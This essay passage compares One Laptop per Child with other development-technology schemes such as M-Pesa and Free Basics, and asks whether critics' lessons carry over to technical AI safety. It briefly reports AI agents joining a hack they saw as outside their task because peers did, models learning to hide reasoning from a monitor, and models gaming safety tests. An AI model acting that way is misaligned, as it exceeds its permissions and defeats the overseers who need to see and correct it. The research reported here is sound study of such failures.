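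In 2006 the bank approved $15.7 million to bring communications to rural Guatemala. Three agencies had to carry out the work, and it took 30 months to get approvals and amend the loan. By the time they were ready, private companies were offering mobile service in the project area, and the number of mobile subscribers in the country had grown from 8 million to 18 million. The government cancelled the work. Judged by its target, the project failed, but many of the people it was meant for got phones anyway. The evaluators found seven projects in which the bank's money was no longer needed, either because companies had expanded their coverage or because governments had built up their own funds.

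Other parts of the review fit the critics' account better. Almost half of the projects assessed had design flaws, including too many components, weak government commitment and too little attention to how people would have to change their work. The evaluators also blamed a failure to consider local needs and abilities. But they found similarly high failure rates in information technology projects run by governments and companies elsewhere, so some of these problems are not unique to development.

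Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, gives an example of ignoring local conditions. Governments in rich countries may save money by replacing clerks with computers. In Africa, public-sector wages could be a tenth of those in the West or less, while the technology cost two to three times as much, so a government that copied the Western plan would be replacing low-paid clerks with expensive computers.

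Heeks also describes a large success. For its 1999 election, South Africa used a bar-code system to register 18.4 million voters in nine days. The account comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in praising the technology, but it also reports that the electoral commission trained 300,000 people, as OLPC's critics would expect of a successful project.

### Internet kiosks in Indian villages

Around 2000, governments, companies and charities in India began opening rural telecentres, places where villagers could pay to use a computer or ask an operator to use it for them. Sharing one computer among a village cost much less than buying a laptop for every child. The operator could also help people who couldn't read or had never used a computer.

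Sustainable Access in Rural India, one of the most closely studied schemes, opened kiosks in villages near Madurai in Tamil Nadu from 2001. Local people ran most of them as small businesses, selling computer lessons, email and help with applications for government certificates. Rajendra Kumar and Michael Best studied the government services in a 2006 article in *The Information Society*. Villagers used these services at first because applying at the kiosk saved a trip to a government office. But the services depended on a few supportive officials and lapsed after those officials moved to other posts.

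In *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters* (2008), Best and Kumar found that a major reason many of the kiosks later closed was that they did not earn enough to cover their costs. The kiosks lacked the institutions they needed to last. Villagers had a use for the certificates, but no office had a lasting duty to process applications from the kiosks, and the operators could not keep them open on fees from lessons and email alone.

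A different kind of kiosk did better. In 2000 the Indian company ITC, which buys soybeans, began putting computers in villages in Madhya Pradesh so that farmers could check prices before deciding where to sell. It also opened warehouses where they could sell to it directly. Aparajita Goyal's 2010 study, *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, found that soybean prices rose by 1 to 3 percent in the affected markets. ITC had a reason to keep the computers running because it wanted the soybeans. But the farmers also got a new buyer, so the gain can't be credited to the technology alone.

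### Sugata Mitra's computer in a wall

The scheme closest to OLPC in its theory of learning was the "Hole in the Wall". In 1999 Sugata Mitra, who worked for the Indian computer-training company NIIT, set a computer with an internet connection into a wall beside a slum in New Delhi and provided no teacher. Children who had never used a computer were soon browsing, drawing and showing each other what they had found. Mitra called this "minimally invasive education", and NIIT set up similar computers elsewhere in India with support from the IFC and others.

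Mitra had good evidence that children could learn the basics of a computer this way. In a study published in 2005, he and his colleagues tested children at 17 rural sites over nine months and found that they became much better at recognising what on-screen icons did. This is a narrow skill, though. Children in Peru also learned to use the XO, but they did no better in mathematics or reading.

Mitra and Ritu Dangwal then ran a much harder test, described in *Limits to Self-organising Systems of Learning* (2010). They left Tamil-speaking children in the village of Kalikuppam to study molecular biology at a computer, using material mostly in English. The children's test scores rose to about the level of pupils at a nearby state school who had been taught the subject. After a local woman who knew no biology had encouraged them for some weeks, their scores rose to the level of pupils at a good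 private school in Delhi.

This result is striking, but it comes from one village, and Mitra helped run the experiment. It also raises doubts about the idea that children need only a computer, because they did best when an adult took an interest in what they were doing, even though she couldn't teach them the subject.

Critics who visited other sites were less impressed. In *Reconceptualizing the Digital Divide* (2002), Mark Warschauer, who later wrote about OLPC with Morgan Ames, described a site in New Delhi where the internet connection rarely worked, there was almost no content in Hindi, and the children spent most of their time on games and drawing. Some parents were unhappy that nobody was teaching the children. Payal Arora's *Hope-in-the-Wall?* (2010) studied two sites in the Himalayan foothills, at Almora and Hawalbagh, where the computers had fallen out of use. She questioned whether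 such schemes could free learning from schools when they often kept the computers on school grounds and used school-style tests to prove that the schemes worked.

The sites that Warschauer and Arora visited may have been unusually bad, just as Kalikuppam may have been unusually good. But their accounts suggest that Mitra's project shared two of OLPC's failures. It ignored local conditions by providing computers without Hindi material for children who read only Hindi, and it lacked institutional support because nobody local had the job of repairing the computers. Mitra, however, made his goal much harder rather than easier when he moved from icons to biology.

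### Tablets in Kenya's schools

Kenya started its national program after OLPC's difficulties were well known. During the 2013 election campaign, Uhuru Kenyatta promised a laptop to every child starting primary school. Disputes over the contract delayed the program for years. The government had switched to tablets by the time it began deliveries in 2016, and it eventually supplied more than a million of them to over 20,000 state primary schools.

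The government had avoided some of OLPC's mistakes. It connected thousands of schools to electricity, trained teachers and supplied lessons based on the national curriculum. Schools also got devices for teachers and a projector, which XO laptops could not connect to. Even so, Kenyan newspapers reported tablets locked in storerooms, stolen or waiting for repair, and the government later turned towards shared computer labs.

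Those reports suggest that maintenance and classroom support were still too weak, which would make this another case of missing institutions. But they are poor evidence of how the tablets affected learning, because schools did not get them by lottery and journalists are more likely to write about tablets locked in a storeroom than about ordinary lessons.

A separate trial in Kenya gives a better idea of what the devices might have added. In *Does Technology Improve Reading Outcomes?* (2016), Benjamin Piper and colleagues tested three ways of adding technology to a reading program that already trained teachers and gave them lesson plans. One group of schools got e-readers for pupils, another got tablets for teachers, and a third got tablets for the officials who coached the teachers. Pupils in all three groups read better than pupils outside the program. But the program did not raise scores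 significantly more with devices in the classroom than without them, and the devices made it more expensive.

This result complicates the critics' explanation, because if lack of support were the only problem, adding devices to a well-supported program should have helped. The lesson plans and coaching may already have given teachers most of the available benefit, making the tablets unnecessary.

### Facebook's Free Basics

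Facebook's Free Basics failed in India for a different reason. The service, which began as Internet.org, let people with a mobile phone open a small selection of websites without paying for data. Facebook launched it in India in 2015 with the phone company Reliance Communications. Mark Zuckerberg argued that some internet access was better than none, and said that half of the people who first went online through Free Basics were paying for full access within 30 days. Some of them would presumably have started paying anyway.

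Opponents of Free Basics objected to Facebook's power to choose which websites people could open for free. A small Indian company might lose customers to a rival whose site was free to open, and people who had never seen the rest of the internet might not know what they were missing. Facebook responded with a large advertising campaign and asked its users to send the telecommunications regulator a prepared message of support. The regulator complained that these messages did not answer its questions. In February 2016 it banned phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the content, which ended Free Basics in India.

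The dispute over Facebook's Free Basics was mainly about who should control access to the internet, and better training or repairs would not have settled it. Facebook had plenty of money and staff. The ban did not show that Free Basics was useless to its intended users, since a service can be useful and still give one company too much power.

Facebook continued the service in dozens of other countries, where researchers did find that it fitted local conditions poorly. In *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), Global Voices tested the app in six countries and found few local services and gaps in the languages it offered. These faults did not determine the outcome in India.

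### M-Pesa and the money Kenyans were already sending

The best-known success is M-Pesa, a service that lets people in Kenya send money by text message. The mobile phone company Safaricom launched it in March 2007, the same year Quanta began mass-producing the XO. A customer gives cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, who adds the amount to the customer's phone account. She can then send the money to her mother in another town, who collects the cash from an agent there.

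Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), report that in 96 percent of Kenyan households at least one person used mobile money. They estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation.

To reach these figures, they followed households from 2008 to 2014 and counted the agents within a kilometre of each home. They then compared households in the same area that gained many agents between 2008 and 2010 with those that gained few. Each extra agent was associated with 1.2 percent higher spending per person in 2014, or 3.1 percent in households headed by women. A household headed by a woman that gained six agents therefore spent about 18.5 percent more per person than one that gained none.

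The comparison works only if agents did not set up where people were about to become richer anyway. Suri and Jack argue that Safaricom expanded too quickly in those years to choose locations carefully, and they show that areas where the number of agents grew quickly had not been richer beforehand. Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, finds this mostly convincing but notes that the number grew faster where more people already had bank accounts.

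Gubbins points to other limits. The survey started with 3,000 households, but the main results use 1,593, and city households were heavily over-represented. Suri and Jack found no overall effect on the change in each household's spending since 2008. Households headed by women gained, while those headed by men seemed, if anything, to lose. This may be because men were sending more money to female relatives, which would help the women without making Kenya richer.

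Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), reject the poverty finding altogether. They say that Suri and Jack had no control group, but the households that gained few or no agents served as one. They also object that many small businesses in Kenya close within a year. This is true, but a family whose shop had failed by 2014 would probably have been spending less by then, so the survey would have picked up some of the damage.

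Bateman and colleagues' point about competition is harder to answer. If a woman opens a stall with money she received through M-Pesa, she may take customers from a trader down the road who has fewer M-Pesa agents nearby. Her gain and the trader's loss would both widen the gap between them, and the study would count the whole gap as a benefit of M-Pesa. They also worry about profits leaving the country, and about debt and gambling, since the same phone account gives people instant loans. A fair account of M-Pesa's effect on Kenya would have to include these harms.

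The evidence is stronger for a more modest benefit. Jack and Suri had earlier found that households using M-Pesa could keep up their spending after an illness or a lost harvest because relatives and friends sent them money. *Mobile money, risk sharing and transaction costs* (2019) repeated the analysis with independently written code and got much the same result, but could not confirm that rural people benefited more than people in cities.

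M-Pesa clearly succeeded as a way of sending money, but its effect on poverty is uncertain. OLPC was not a clear success even as a product, since many children who had an XO laptop hardly used it.

### What M-Pesa had that OLPC lacked

Before M-Pesa, Kenyans were already sending money home by giving it to someone who was travelling or making a long journey themselves, which was slow and risky. Safaricom, which launched M-Pesa, only had to persuade them that a phone was a better way to do it, whereas OLPC had to persuade children to take up programming and teachers to change how they taught.

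Safaricom also paid the agents its service depended on. They earned a commission on deposits and withdrawals, so a shopkeeper had a reason to learn the system and keep enough cash in the till. Suri and Jack count 110,000 agents in Kenya, compared with 2,700 cash machines. David Souter, an early sceptic of OLPC, complains in a column for APC that buying equipment without paying for its upkeep is a waste of money. M-Pesa's users covered its upkeep through fees. School laptops bring in no fees, so a government has to pay for their upkeep every year.

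Kenya's central bank let Safaricom start M-Pesa without a banking licence, as long as it kept customers' money in a separate trust account. When the banks complained, the government ordered a review and then allowed the service to continue. Safaricom had some luck, since a more cautious central bank might have stopped M-Pesa before anyone knew whether it worked.

Above all, the designers changed their plan. The British government had given Vodafone, which part-owned Safaricom, £1 million to develop financial services for mobile phones, and the designers originally planned to handle small loans. In a pilot in 2005 and 2006, a few hundred customers of a microfinance organisation were supposed to receive and repay their loans by phone, but they also started using the system to send money to each other. Safaricom made these transfers the main purpose of the service before launching it nationally.

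M-Pesa's designers changed their goal honestly, because they did so before the launch and chose a new goal that they could easily have failed to meet. If few people had sent money, M-Pesa would have failed. The designers had begun with a technical product and a wrong idea of what people needed, much as a solutionist would, but they learned of their mistake from a few hundred customers instead of a few hundred thousand.

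M-Pesa is also a selected case, chosen because it succeeded. By the end of 2015 there were 271 mobile money services in 93 countries, according to Suri and Jack, but only about a third of the 411 million registered accounts had been active in the previous 90 days. The World Bank's evaluators found that the IFC's early mobile banking projects had fallen short of their aims. In South Africa, where many more people had bank accounts than in Kenya, the phone company Vodacom closed its version of M-Pesa in 2016. Paid agents were evidently not enough where fewer people needed the service.

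### How the cases compare

The table compares these schemes with OLPC on its three failures. The entries are judgements, and those for Kenya's tablets are the least certain because the evidence on use comes mainly from press reports.

| Scheme | Ignored local conditions | Missing institutions | Redefined goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecentres near Madurai | Partly: too little demand for paid services | Yes: no lasting government support | No clear sign |
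| Hole in the Wall | Yes at the Delhi site: almost nothing in Hindi | Yes at the sites Arora studied | No: later aims were harder |
| Kenya's school tablets | Partly avoided: power and lessons supplied | Probably: weak maintenance and support | No clear sign |
| Free Basics in India | Not the main reason | No | No clear sign |
| Rural access project in Guatemala | Yes, in one respect: private phone service grew faster than planned | No: agencies existed but acted slowly | No |
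| M-Pesa in Kenya | At first, then corrected after the pilot | No: paid agents | No: honest change before launch |

Four of the six schemes ignored local conditions, at least partly or at first, and three lacked or probably lacked an organisation to keep them going, which gives the critics some support. But Free Basics had none of the three failings the critics describe. The project in Guatemala fits their account only loosely, because its main problem was delay and a good repair or training service would not have saved it. M-Pesa avoided all three failings, although it did not begin with a correct account of what its users needed.

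None of the other schemes clearly redefined its goal as OLPC did. That failure may be rarer, or it may just be harder to detect, because the operator of a village kiosk leaves no record of public promises. Negroponte repeated his for years, so anyone can compare them with what OLPC's leaders said later.

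## Whether the lessons carry over to technical AI safety

The fourth step in the critics' argument is that technical AI safety programs share the features that made OLPC fail. This analogy is weaker if the two cases also differ in ways that would change the result.

Every doubt about the OLPC case also applies to the analogy. The claim that OLPC failed for lack of institutions is only a reasonable guess about why pupils learned no more, and a critic who uses it to warn AI researchers is applying that guess to a very different field.

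### The solutionism trap

Critics have also charged AI research with solutionism. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five "traps" for researchers in fair machine learning, who try to build algorithms that treat groups of people fairly. One of these, the solutionism trap, is overlooking the possibility that the best answer to a problem involves no technology.

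Selbst and colleagues' main example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, which judges consult when deciding whom to release before trial. Researchers who start from the software will ask how to make its errors equal for Black and white defendants, but not whether the court needs it. If the aim is to keep fewer people in jail before trial, a state could by default release anyone accused of a non-violent crime. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to compare the software with policies like that, and with what courts already do, before building anything.

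Better software can't always make up for a mistaken starting point. People disagree about what fairness means and change their minds about it, but a program has to use one definition. A court may also be too complicated to model, and a rough model can make the court's decisions worse.

Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for judging software alone when the outcome also depends on the people using it. Suppose the software recommends detaining 20 out of 100 defendants in each of two groups, which is fair if fairness means equal detention rates. If judges overrule it and release 10 of the 20 in one group but only 2 of the 20 in the other, the court detains 10 people from one group and 18 from the other, which is unfair by the same measure.

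They also warn against "closure by redefinition", a term from the sociology of technology for redefining a problem as one the available tool already solves. OLPC's Rodrigo Arboleda did much the same when he judged the project by whether anyone had a monopoly on laptops.

Selbst and colleagues worked on fair machine learning and did not think it impossible. They recommend pilot studies and accept that researchers should go ahead with technology where it turns out to be the best option. Someone who avoids the solutionism trap may therefore still build something.

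### How critics extend the charge to AI safety

Much of technical AI safety is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces alignment to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who feared that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues turned such fears into five technical problems, including how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating.

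In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues were early to apply the five traps to AI safety and two other branches of AI research. They found that AI safety researchers thought about society mainly where human survival was at stake, and then treated the problem largely as matching a machine's objective to people's. They wanted the field to compare different ways AI and society might fit together.

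Lazar and Nelson (2023) brought the charge to a wider audience in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, one that studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

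The most explicit accusation of solutionism is in Pi's (2025) *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, which cites Selbst and colleagues and lists three symptoms. Safety researchers treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, as inevitable, so they do not ask whether anyone should build it. They take money from the companies building it. They also leave decisions to closed meetings of experts, such as an invitation-only summit in San Francisco. Pi prefers the Paris summit's public consultation, which drew over 10,000 contributions from citizens.

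The claim about inevitability does not fit the whole field. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, as saying that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until alignment is solved. People who want to stop AGI do not think it inevitable. Großmann still objects that the institute treats alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all, after which development could safely resume.

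Pi's complaint about funding is more serious. In an open review of the commentary, Elsner (2025) found this complaint the most interesting of the three, but wondered whether the critical research Pi calls for already exists under other names. Many people who think companies should not build these systems avoid the term "AI safety", and some avoid "AI". If that research does exist, the problem may be that governments listen to one group of researchers and ignore another.

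*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a company pays people to rank a chatbot's answers, trains a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. The usual criteria for a good answer are that it is helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers who proposed these criteria chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable", and a later team let its paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

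Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this leaves the hardest question, whose values the system should follow, to raters who may not represent the people it affects. Raters also judge answers out of context, while much of the harm depends on who reads an answer and what they do next. And because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training for high ratings can produce a chatbot that flatters its users. Some of the supporting claims, such as that language models cannot reason, are out of date, but these objections do not depend on them.

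The 2024 preprint *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* called the technique "woefully insufficient" for AI safety. The journal version is slightly milder, calling it "deeply insufficient", and adds that it may be counterproductive if people treat it as a complete answer. Both versions acknowledge that it has improved language models.

OLPC does not appear in the papers by Selbst, Pi, or Dahlgren Lindström and their colleagues, or in the abstract of Lazar and Nelson's article. The closest case in Selbst and colleagues' paper is the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Souter (2021) draws lessons from OLPC in *Inside the digital society*, but for technology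 in education. Anyone arguing from OLPC to AI safety therefore has to make the comparison themselves.

### What the two cases would have to share

For the analogy to work, AI safety programs would need four features that plausibly contributed to OLPC's problems:

1. They express a social aim as a technical target.
2. The designers live far from the people affected.
3. Prestige and money go to the technical part.
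4. The designers leave the complements to others.

AI safety strongly shows the first of these features. OLPC wanted children to learn but counted laptops. Similarly, a company that uses RLHF wants its chatbot to respect human values but measures a prediction of how people would rate its answers. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues that shows how such a measure can diverge from the goal. As they trained a model harder to score well on an imperfect substitute for human judgement, its performance by a better standard first rose and then fell. The laptop count was a worse target, because it could keep rising however little children learned. But a rating can mislead in a way the laptop count could not, because training pushes the system towards answers that raters wrongly favour.

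AI safety resembles One Laptop per Child less closely in its distance from the people affected. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, describes it in Stanford HAI (2024) as a culture with its own terms, texts and claims to knowledge. One of the community's main forums limits contributions to people its moderators consider expert. Such a group can easily miss what a welfare claimant or a content moderator would notice. But safety researchers use AI systems every day, and a catastrophe would kill them too, whereas none of the XO laptop's designers had to teach thirty children with it.

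Money and prestige do favour the technical work. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, points out in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* that companies describe the danger as a problem of alignment, and that solving it on their terms could earn them trillions of dollars. The conflict of interest is in one respect worse than OLPC's, because AI companies pay for research into dangers that their own products create. OLPC had sponsors with products to sell, but it was a nonprofit and had not created the bad schools it hoped to improve.

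The complements to a safety technique include rules that require companies to use it, inspectors who check that they do, and someone with the authority to withdraw a dangerous system. Technical researchers mostly do not supply these. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", which proposed that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, says that those who deploy an AI "will need to take responsibility" for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. OLPC likewise expected governments to train teachers and repair laptops. This resemblance should worry safety researchers most, because the evidence that missing complements did damage is better than the evidence for the other three resemblances. In Birmingham, Alabama, for example, broken XOs went unrepaired because nobody had the job of repairing them.

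### Where the comparison breaks down

A government that wanted children to learn more could have hired teachers, treated children for worms or fed them at school instead of buying laptops. But when an AI system behaves dangerously, the defect is in the system itself, and no law or agency can remove it without technical work.

Großmann describes an example from 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and had taken part anyway. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Better institutions might have kept the agents isolated, or made OpenAI pay for the damage. But somebody has to train agents differently if they are to stop when they recognise an attack as out of bounds.

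Institutions can also forbid the system, the one option that requires no such repair. Pi points to nuclear weapons and research on human embryos, where treaties and ethical rules limited the research as well as its use. Selbst and colleagues accuse researchers of overlooking non-technical solutions like this. A ministry could decline the XO laptop and keep its money. Banning a powerful AI system is harder because a country must also persuade other countries not to build it.

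AI also spreads whether or not anyone works on its safety. Peru would not have wasted money on XOs if Negroponte had given up in 2006, but companies would still release AI systems if every alignment researcher resigned tomorrow, and they would know less about how those systems might go wrong.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason not to overstate this difference. In his December 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he describes a "ditch of danger", in which partial success at alignment can put more dangerous systems into use. Companies have little reason to release a system that ignores instructions, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it is safe enough to trust.

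AI safety research also differs from One Laptop per Child in its approach to testing. Negroponte saw no need for trials, and in a 2006 TED talk that Young quotes, he said that to criticise a humanitarian, nonprofit effort was "a little bit stupid, actually". AI safety researchers regularly publish evidence against their own methods, and Großmann cites several examples. Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing. Rein and Kaufman found gaps in the coverage of monitoring systems already in use. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests, so a good score may partly reflect a model's familiarity with testing.

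This is an advantage over OLPC, but most of these tests measure only an intermediate step. They show whether a model refuses a request or a monitor notices an attack. The equivalent for OLPC would be a test of whether children could use the XO, which they could. The trials in Peru went further and measured mathematics and reading. Researchers could measure common harms in a similar way, for example by comparing fraud among a bank's customers before and after its chatbot gets a new safeguard. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so for the largest risks they will have to rely on tests of intermediate steps and on argument.

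Many safety researchers also say that technical work is not enough. Krueger told his audience of technical researchers that safety is "not purely a technical problem". He argued that companies will spend too little on safety because a company that makes its system safer pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. He added that nearly all the technical work people usually discuss aims at making systems safe, and that researchers should do much more to support governance. He later contributed to *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on both Selbst's and Lazar's criticisms. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which proposes a technical way to make language models' output more diverse, acknowledges that it risks "the same solutionism trap" and calls technical solutions one lever among many.

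Giving such statements too much weight would be inconsistent, since OLPC's charter contained a similar disclaimer. When a commenter on Casper's essay said that almost every alignment researcher talks about governance, Casper replied that large parts of the community act as if technique were sufficient. The commenter answered that Casper was counting only people who do technical work, so their actions would naturally be technical. Casper would need to show that the field as a whole neglects institutions, and the commenter could name organisations that had moved from alignment research into governance.

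Finally, regulators need technical measurements. A law against releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon cannot be enforced until somebody can test for that ability. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the committee that advises the US government on AI wanted attention to broader social concerns and also government support for research on technical audits and controlled tests with people. Safety research can therefore help to build one of its own complements, enforceable regulation, whereas the XO laptop did nothing to create the repair service it depended on.

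However, measuring a system does not ensure that anyone acts on the result, and Pi notes that many evaluation organisations share funders with the policy institutes that recommend evaluation. Großmann also cites proofs that no general procedure can certify good behaviour in every situation for sufficiently powerful kinds of system. These proofs concern the worst case, so tests for particular dangers can still be useful, just as a crash test is useful without covering every possible accident.

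### Useless, insufficient or a drain on other work

People could draw three conclusions from OLPC, each requiring different evidence: that technical safety work is useless, that it is insufficient, or that it takes effort away from other needs.

To show that technical AI safety work is useless, a critic would need evidence like the Peruvian result, such as a finding that AI systems with a safety technique caused no less harm than similar systems without it. The critics themselves do not claim that it is useless. Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control, and *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues against fixing an AI system's values in advance, expressly denies that specifying values is useless. The analogy does not show it either, because the failure of laptops without support to raise test scores is not evidence about whether training can stop a chatbot from explaining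 how to make a bomb.

Safety work might even do harm, as Krueger's ditch of danger suggests. Suppose 2 percent of deployments cause a serious accident, and a new technique halves the rate. If companies make 100 deployments without the technique, they cause two accidents. If the technique makes AI attractive enough for them to make 300, they cause three. Casper also worries that progress on alignment speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous. To show that a technique did harm, researchers would have to know how many deployments happened only because it existed, and neither Krueger nor Casper estimates that.

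The claim that technical work is insufficient carries over to AI safety. To support it, a critic only needs to show that serious harm can occur even when a technique works, or that companies can decline to use it. Casper says that alignment would be enough only if the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems caused no catastrophe. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where reactors and bombs reliably do what they are designed to do but the world is still in danger of nuclear war. Großmann adds that individually well-behaved systems can cause harm together, for example through competition.

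These arguments are convincing, but they don't depend on OLPC. The laptops only illustrate a product that arrived without its complements. Uruguay's government did supply repair and internet access, and test scores still did not rise, which is a reason not to add complements indiscriminately. The claim that complements matter is useful only when it is specific. For instance, someone might predict that companies will skip an expensive safety test unless an outside inspector can block the release, and then test this by comparing companies that face such an inspector with companies that do not.

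Whether technical work draws effort from other needs is still an open question. In Peru the laptops fairly clearly did, since the ministry could have spent the money on something else for the same schools. Lazar and Nelson's observation about trust and safety teams hints at a similar trade-off in AI companies, but a company might have cut those teams anyway to save money. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a different version of the worry, that the profit motive turns alignment work into "product development in disguise". If so, the displaced work would include research on long-term dangers that safety researchers themselves want done.

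The commenter who debated Casper thought that technical and institutional work plainly did not compete. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses need both safer equipment and people who insist on its use, and inventing the equipment is worthwhile even if a laboratory ignores it. The commenter is right that both are needed, but the same donor may still have to choose between them. The main funders' accounts could show whether grants for governance fell as grants for technical work rose. It would also help to know what technical researchers do when they leave the field, because if most go on to build more powerful AI, technical safety is hardly taking them from public policy. The most important evidence would come from legislatures, where a promise of better alignment may persuade lawmakers to put off a rule they would otherwise have passed.

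## Signs of the same failures in AI safety programs

AI safety programs resemble OLPC in some ways that plausibly contributed to its failure, but the resemblance does not show that any of them is failing. Showing that requires a sign that would be present if the program were failing and absent otherwise. The known cases, like the critics' list of development projects, are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each failure is.

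### Safeguards outside the laboratory

OLPC designed a laptop for conditions that many of its users did not live in. An AI safeguard fails in a similar way when it works in its developer's tests but not where people use the model. A developer can look for this failure by running the same test in both settings and checking for a gap between the results.

OpenAI described such a gap in August 2025, on the day the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. The chatbot might rightly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. People in distress often talk for a long time, so OpenAI could have tested long conversations before anyone depended on them. That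 October it reported results from a new test of difficult long conversations, estimating that its latest model behaved as intended more than 95 percent of the time. This is the company's own estimate, but the test is much closer to real use.

The American midterm elections of 2026 are a more closely studied case. Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so a model trained a year earlier can give an old deadline. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic prepared its Claude models. A banner on Claude.ai sends people who ask about voting to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Anthropic also gave two models 600 election-related requests, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and reported that the models responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 percent of the time. In another test, the models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent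 of questions about the midterms. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the elections were consistently getting up-to-date information. But a model can search the web and still give the wrong date, and none of the published figures measures how often Claude's answers about voting were correct.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9 percent of the sampled answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared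 with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

NPR reported the test in November 2026. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web interface.

If Anthropic is right, the case closely fits the definition of ignoring local conditions, because many people use Claude through other companies' products, where they may not see the banner. Anthropic had also known about the difference for more than two years. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that during the 2024 election campaign, an Anthropic staff member told Proof News that the safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that the company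 hoped to improve the developer version later.

If the testers are right, Claude was about as inaccurate on the web as through the developer interface. The choice of interface would then matter less than what Anthropic chose to measure, since it had checked whether Claude looked for current information but had not published a check of the answers. Asking Claude the same questions through both interfaces on the same day, and publishing the two error rates, would show which explanation is better.

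In an earlier test, in June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, asked six models about voting in ten states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026), which reports the results, warns that the five models tested through developer interfaces may lack the election safeguards in the consumer versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had searched the web for 95 percent of Anthropic's questions, answered 64 percent of the institute's English questions accurately and completely.

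That figure makes Claude look less reliable than it was. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they marked an answer down if it left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Across all six models, 71 percent of English answers were accurate and complete, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest were accurate but incomplete.

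Only 55 percent of the answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, and 18 percent were outdated or wrong. Gardner reports a different problem in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, where the chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer on 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. A developer who tests only in English will miss both problems, which would have been easy to foresee because millions of American voters speak Spanish at home.

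Some safeguards carried over between settings. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on false claims about, for example, voting machines or votes by noncitizens. All six models usually rejected the claims, and none endorsed them more than 4 percent of the time. They did about as well in Spanish, and five of the models did so without any safeguards that exist only in the consumer versions. An AI model graded these answers, and people checked only 5 percent of them but found few grading errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used through its developer interface, also gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of ordinary voting questions in English and 82 percent in Spanish.

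The difference probably arises because a false claim about an old controversy stays false, so a model can learn in training to reject it, whereas a registration deadline has to come from a current source each time. Developers can therefore expect safeguards that rely on fresh information to fail in new settings more often than those that rely on training, but they can also repair the safeguards that fail. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, and States United's *AI and Elections* found in August 2026 that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate, though their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

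### Flaws that nobody has time to fix

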